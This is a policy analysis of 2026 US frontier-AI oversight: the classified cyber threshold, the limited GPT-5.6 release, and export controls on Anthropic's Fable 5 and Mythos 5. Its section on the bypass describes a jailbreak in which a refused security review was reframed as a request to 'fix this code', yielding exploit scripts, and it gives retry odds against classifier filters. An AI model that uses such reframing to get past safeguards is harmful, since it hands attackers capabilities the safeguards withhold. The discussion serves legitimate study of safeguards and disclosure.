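UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Neither it nor CAISI issues export licences. For closed models, both depend on developers for early access and for versions with the safeguards disabled. If the safeguards are on, testers mostly learn how well they work. Open-weight models are easier to examine independently because the institutes can run them on their own computers.

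In June 2026 Anthropic promised to give designated US government partners earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for their tests. These commitments were voluntary, though Anthropic also called for binding rules for every frontier developer. The offer would help CAISI test models more thoroughly but make it more dependent on a company whose exports CAISI's parent department controls.

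The tests can be quick and inexpensive to run. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, a week before the model's launch. At the median cost per run, the twelve runs came to about $2,000 in model usage. Few people, however, can design a realistic network, notice when a model has cheated and judge what a result means, and governments compete for them with the companies whose models they test.

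## Executive Order 14409 and the classified threshold

UK AISI and CAISI publish many of their results, but the American government's threshold for offensive cyber capability is classified. President Trump ordered agencies to set one when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before BIS used export law against Anthropic's models. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can voluntarily submit it for government review before release.

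The order does not mention export controls. But when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, foreign customers and nearly all American customers had to do without the model. For the foreign customers, the effect was much the same as that of an export control.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order contains no score, list of abilities or computing figure. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, contrasts it with the compute thresholds that the federal government used before. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is absolute or incremental.

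Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to those partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October, the government could have it from 1 September, about six weeks before the public. Press accounts such as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

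| Task | Who does it | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, and Commerce |
| Determine the threshold | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the CISA director, and others from the Department of War |
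| Choose trusted partners | Developers and "the Federal Government" | Not specified |

The order does not specify who decides whether a particular model passes the threshold. The NSA presumably does, since it runs the classified side of the process.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws, including BIS's export powers, so section 3(c) does not ban licensing. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer who felt coerced could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c).

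### From a civilian institute to the NSA

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and is not among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST, even though CAISI was the body with experience testing these models. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May Commerce added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

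Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. Officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It probably knows more than any civilian institute about what foreign governments can already do, and an incremental threshold depends on that knowledge. It can also build tests around attack methods that nobody could safely publish. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing.

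The main drawback of classification is that outsiders cannot check the NSA's work. Critics can argue about small token budgets and saturated benchmarks in the civilian tests because the institutes describe their methods. The NSA could make the same mistakes without anyone outside government noticing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

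The NSA also has its own interests. In the 1990s it helped decide which encryption products could leave the country, while its own work depended on foreigners using weak encryption. It spies on foreign networks, so it could use a model that finds unfixed flaws, and the review gives it access to the model before most of the people who would fix those flaws. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework is supposed to restrict how the government uses the models it receives for review, but the public cannot read those restrictions.

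The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive details about many companies' models would accumulate in federal systems, making those systems attractive to attackers.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened in a release before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

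OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman was blunter in a memo to employees quoted by Quartz (2026), writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably more accurate. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants. It adds that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not restrictions this severe.

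OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, as below its Critical level. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and produced building blocks for exploits but did not assemble a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI also reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. The officials seem to have used Mythos as their reference point, which set a lower threshold than OpenAI's Critical level.

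OpenAI said publicly that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". It called the limited preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to CNBC, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. Those changes may have made the model safer, but they resulted from a private negotiation rather than a test with a known pass mark.

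Commerce played a much larger role in practice than the order gives it. CAISI tested the model, and the Commerce Secretary was among the senior officials Altman dealt with.

### A framework that only participants can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official said the government did not have to "broadcast" unclassified documents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would get the details.

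What outsiders know comes mainly from another Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), which relied on several sources briefed on the White House meetings. By their account:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models are outside it.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does.
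- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release. That would reduce the risk of testing a weak version and releasing a stronger one, as happened with the early results for Mythos Preview.

If "state-of-the-art" has its usual meaning, a company whose new model only matches last year's best might avoid review. This would keep the number of reviews manageable, but it would do little to protect a hospital whose network last year's best model could already break into.

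The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall their weights after release. One counterargument is that reviewing American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal site Lawfare. His questions included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear how trusted partners are chosen. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that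 a place on the list is one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

### Later releases and the claim of mandatory review

The NSA does not appear to have publicly designated any covered frontier model, so it is difficult to tell which releases have gone through the framework. GPT-6 Astra may have. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned wider access within days. OpenAI had already delayed the release for extra safety tests because, according to Axios, it found that the model could reach OpenAI's own Critical level. The staged launch is therefore not evidence that the federal framework was in use.

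Some commercial websites go further and describe review as compulsory. CloudEagle's *US Commerce Department Now Requires National Security Review* (10 August 2026) tells customers that major model launches now need government review. CloudEagle sells software for tracking a company's AI tools. The article cites no regulation or official statement, and its two examples, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, had launched before August.

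No official source appears to support the claim. The order disclaims any such requirement, and a White House official repeated in July that companies need no permission. Ten days after CloudEagle's article, Sexton still described review as voluntary and argued that Congress should make it mandatory. CloudEagle may have mistaken the events of June for a general rule.

### Whether this is licensing in fact

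One can argue that the system amounts to licensing without claiming that a hidden regulation exists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, did so in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. The paper calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the removal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

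In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which are the main things a licensing authority decides. In his view, the export order against Anthropic is the threat behind the government's requests, because a developer that has seen a competitor's models disappear from the market will think hard before refusing.

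Conner also worries about favouritism. In one hypothetical case, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one. In another, it holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the President's family has invested. Without published rules, the public might never find out. He accepts, however, that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

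These critics come from different political camps. The Center for American Progress is progressive, while Adam Thierer is at the free-market R Street Institute. Thierer told Semafor that Trump's "de facto licensing regime" looked more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

The White House says companies remain free to release what they like. An official told Axios about GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." The law and policy site Just Security points out that the order could hardly have created a mandatory licence, because it invokes no statute that would authorise one and courts would soon block a permit system without such authority. This limits what the government can formally demand, but it also makes informal requests more attractive, because a court has little to review when a company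 agrees to one.

The timing partly supports the White House. OpenAI was already working with officials before the order against Anthropic, so that order cannot be the only reason it cooperated. But the approval of individual customers came after that order, and OpenAI had neither expected nor wanted it. The executive order would not have stopped OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but OpenAI had no assurance that BIS would not treat it as it had treated Anthropic two weeks earlier. "Voluntary" therefore describes the executive order accurately, but OpenAI had little choice about cooperating.

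A developer that declined a request, launched anyway and suffered no reprisal would be better evidence that the system is voluntary, but there is no known case. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the framework, which is a fair concern if they really are free to refuse.

In some ways the arrangement offers companies less than a licence would. The encryption rules of 2000 let an exporter ship to non-government users if thirty days passed without an objection. The 2026 order also gives the government up to 30 days, but has no rule for what happens when that period ends. A developer gets no approval to rely on if officials change their minds, and no formal refusal to appeal against.

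The benchmark could later support a full licensing system. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3(c) as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", but argues that it also creates the structure a mandatory regime would need.

### Secrecy and a public screen

According to The Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument is convincing for the tests themselves. Published tasks would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA, and foreign developers could train their models on the tasks. An American developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Even when nobody cheats, publication makes a benchmark less reliable because solutions can end up in training data, as may have happened with ExploitBench.

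Publishing a deadline or the name of the office that makes the decision does not carry these risks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". It is also not unusual for the government to publish rules that it expects to change. The Commerce Department publicly revised its encryption rules several times between 1996 and 2000.

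Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the big developers have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor reports a concern that unbriefed companies may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Most small developers probably have nothing to submit, but they cannot confirm this without knowing the threshold.

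A public screening test before the classified ones could take Chilson's distinction further. Developers would run the public test themselves and could release any model that scored below a published threshold without contacting the government. Models that scored above it would go to the NSA, which would use its classified tests to decide whether to designate them.

A screen could test each model ten times on a network like UK AISI's The Last Ones and require further review if the model completed the attack at least once. Only Mythos Preview would have needed further review in April 2026, but at least four closed models would have by July. The screen would miss some models by chance. A model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts has a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten, but only a 4 per cent chance of failing 30. At Mythos Preview's list prices, 30 attempts would cost at most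 $375,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

A more serious problem is that a developer could avoid the NSA by tuning its model to do badly on the public network, or by testing it with poor tools. Companies have a reason not to do this because they like to advertise high scores, but they could advertise results from other tests instead. The NSA would have to spot-check some models that fell below the threshold, which it could do with its classified tests, since developers could not prepare for them.

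The public screen would also become outdated. Once nearly every new frontier model passed it, the NSA would again be testing almost all of them, and the government would need to build a harder screen. This matters less than it would for an export threshold, because a high score would lead only to another test, not to a loss of foreign customers.

A screen would help developers whose models are well below the threshold, because they would know they could go ahead. It would do much less for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models would go to the NSA anyway. A binding deadline, a named official who has to decide, and a right to see the results would help them more. The order already lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a right to see the results would not require publishing the tests.

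## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access, under controls that lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so by Friday night nobody outside the company could use either model.

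| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | With a few members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign nationals; Anthropic shuts it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for more than 100 American institutions |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn; back in public use the next day | Controls withdrawn |

### Two products from one model

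Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, but many accounts of the order confusingly write only "Mythos". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the restricted model as the one launched in April. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) omits the version numbers when it describes Lutnick's first letter. But the letter named "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing members presumably kept access to Mythos Preview.

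Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or spyware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Professionals do this work every day, but Fable 5 blocks it because Anthropic cannot yet limit it to people it trusts.
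- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or repairing known flaws. Any blocks here are mistakes.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin," and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

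Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how far it goes. A user who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have Mythos 5's abilities without Anthropic's vetting, while one who got only into the safety margin would have abilities that competing models already offered.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. It was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and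 the next morning. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

Most of what is known about Friday comes from anonymous sources who disagree. An official told Axios that the administration started early in the day and spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received the demand by phone at 1 p.m., with 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with senior officials. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to pull the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

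Lutnick's "is informed" letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", including some of its own staff (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Lawyers doubted that he had the authority to control remote access, and one customer soon sued.

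Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 went offline at about 10 p.m. The company already barred users in China, so the order mostly cut off Americans and people in countries with which the United States had no particular dispute.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic shared the Amazon research with the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

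According to Anthropic's summary, the model identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's first account, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, had mentioned only that the model had found minor, known flaws.

The accounts may differ partly because they use different names for the same thing. A script can test a patch by attempting the attack, so Moussouris could call it a patch test while an official calls it an exploit. Anthropic said the bypass involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But Anthropic's own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block, so officials could reasonably conclude that the safeguard had failed.

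David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case on X the next day. He said a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer product and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's view that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

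Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said testers, including the American government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Both sides could be describing the same calls, since an official who wanted the model offline that afternoon might well have heard a request for more time as a refusal.

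Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the single exploit, including Kimi K2.7 and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, had an obvious interest in the result, and gave no success rates. But the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check, and Moussouris reached a similar view of the research. The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker nothing new, since a Chinese intelligence officer could have got them from a Chinese model.

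The comparison is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Testing it on flaws easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to find does not show whether the same prompts would make Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on harder code, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fail. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" but did not describe such a test. The comparison also covers only Amazon's report, although five other companies had called the White House.

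### The government's reasons

The administration was also assessing the underlying model, whereas Anthropic was assessing the answers that the bypass produced. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. If the underlying model is dangerous enough, even a harmless bypass is worrying, because it suggests that other bypasses could be found.

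This argument is flawed because it applies to every safeguard now in use. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. Tech Policy Press likewise called a jailbreak-proof model an unattainable standard and recommended layers of imperfect defences. The government never published how much resistance it would have accepted.

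In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how they would use them. Officials gave reporters other reasons.

Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic described the organisation as a global telecoms company and said Anthropic had cut it off without being threatened. The dates suggest that the organisation had access to Mythos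 Preview, since Mythos 5 was not yet out. An order that left Mythos Preview alone would have been a strange response to that access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the Fable jailbreak.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a coherent reason for delay, but it has little to do with the jailbreak, because repairing Fable 5 would not have made government networks safer against other attacks.

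Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the executive order. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to launch Fable 5, but a source close to the company said only that it gave several warnings of the launch and the government did not object. The agencies had until August to write the framework under that order, so in June Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

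Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some frontier models might need export restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the government wanted to punish the company, though the government lifted the order quickly, which is some evidence that it did not.

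### The objection that defenders lose most

On 14 June security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatures that evening. The letter stayed open, so later reports give higher counts: more than 80 in Dawn, more than 100 in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, and more than 120 in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia.

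They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without denying attackers anything, because GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could also do what had alarmed the White House. Stamos said Amazon had not claimed anything close to finding all the flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. He also believed China was already using and stockpiling software flaws, which made this a bad time to slow repairs.

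Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the exemptions for defensive work that the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in 2017, made the same case. The June order had no such exemption. She argued that removing the behaviour in Amazon's report would inevitably make the model worse at finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs, which is the work defenders do.

Some in the profession criticised the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded the security company Embroidery, thought its claims contradicted each other. He also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway, because Anthropic limited it to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

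Korman has a point, because if GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could do the same security work, defenders could switch to them, so they lost little in 18 days. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was better at programming and therefore at repairs, even if its answers to hackers were unremarkable. But its classifiers blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, it became "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

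The objection is stronger for Mythos 5, which was not part of any consumer product and went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted for defensive work. It is strongest for the organisations abroad, because the order cut off defenders in partner countries and the first permissions went only to American organisations, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Cutting off foreign defenders could hurt the United States too. CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* gives the example of American bases in Japan, which depend on local power, water and communications. Nobody appears to have measured how many flaws went unrepaired because of the shutdown, and Glasswing members probably still had Mythos Preview.

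### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 partners on the list, including government agencies. An Indian engineer at an American company on the list could now use the model without a licence, but a London hospital that was not on it still could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the controls on Fable 5 as they were.

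Lutnick withdrew all the controls four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep its commitments or if circumstances changed. No published rule placed the same obligations on Anthropic's competitors.

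Anthropic also promised to pass on its reports about attackers before publishing them. This and its offer of early access to new models went further than the original dispute required, since a better filter would have dealt with Amazon's bypass. Early access gives officials a chance to object before the next launch.

The filter was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the remaining answers might contain information too vague to help an attacker. Those remaining cases matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Repeated attempts with the same prompt would not be independent, however, and Anthropic's monitoring should detect a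 hundred blocked requests. The 99 per cent figure also applies only to this technique, and someone could look for a different one.

The classifier also raised more false alarms. In a statement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 until it had refined the classifier. It did not publish the false-alarm rate. This bears out part of Moussouris's prediction, since Anthropic could block the behaviour only by also blocking some ordinary repairs. In July Moussouris was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

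According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when it ordered the models restricted. But strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and this is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI, whose parent department had just been controlling the company's exports.

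### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores jailbreaks on four criteria. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The answers speed up the work of expert attackers |
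| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

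Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been serious if no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. But if the same prompts could make Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can, the technique would score well above zero on capability gain. It would probably also score high on breadth, because a request to fix code works on almost any program. The scale shows that the two sides needed to test in June whether the prompts could do this, but it could not have settled their dispute without that test.

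The discoverability score may measure the risk from criminals better than the risk from intelligence services. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores low, which is sensible if the main worry is people copying it from the internet. But a foreign intelligence service can search for its own jailbreaks, and Amazon reported this one only two days after the launch.

Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme does not pay researchers, but it does not require them to sign a confidentiality agreement and lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* calls it much more transparent than usual but too narrow, because it excludes jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

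The draft scale includes no guidance on what a government should do at any level. Commerce could accept that a jailbreak was CJS-1 and still restrict the model, because its officials had objected to the model's underlying abilities as well as to the bypass of its safeguards.

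## Whether the June 2026 order was lawful

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department could lawfully require Anthropic to get a licence for every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The one known lawsuit over the order ended after Commerce withdrew the controls. The order looks defensible as a control on model weights, but much less so as a ban on foreigners using the models.

### The two authorities in the letter

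Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers emerging technology, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used its emerging-technology power before.

Section 4817 works in two stages. First, several agencies identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The statute requires them to consider what other countries have developed, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". The Commerce Secretary then controls the identified technologies, and can use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

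The statute therefore permits an "is informed" letter only for technology that the agencies have already identified. Commerce does not appear to have published any such finding about Fable, Mythos or similar models, and the three days between their launch and the letter left no time for public comment. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask whether it had followed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

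The sentence in the statute that allows interim controls applies only to technology already identified, so "interim" more naturally describes a control that lasts until BIS publishes a rule. The government could reply that an interim control is useless in an emergency if it has to wait months for comments. It could also point out that the statute does not say when the comment period must take place, or argue that earlier work on AI in general was enough to identify the technology.

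The worldwide scope of the order is less of a problem under section 4817. The section requires a licence for at least the embargoed countries and does not limit which others can be added, but the Secretary must consider which countries face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The letter applied the same restrictions to a hospital in Norway as to a military unit in Russia, and News Times reports that Lutnick did not explain why they were necessary.

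Section 744.22(b), by contrast, is procedurally easy to satisfy, because it applies to any item subject to the EAR and needs no comment period. But it requires an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the users narrowly, as intelligence organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Another section covers these countries' other intelligence services.

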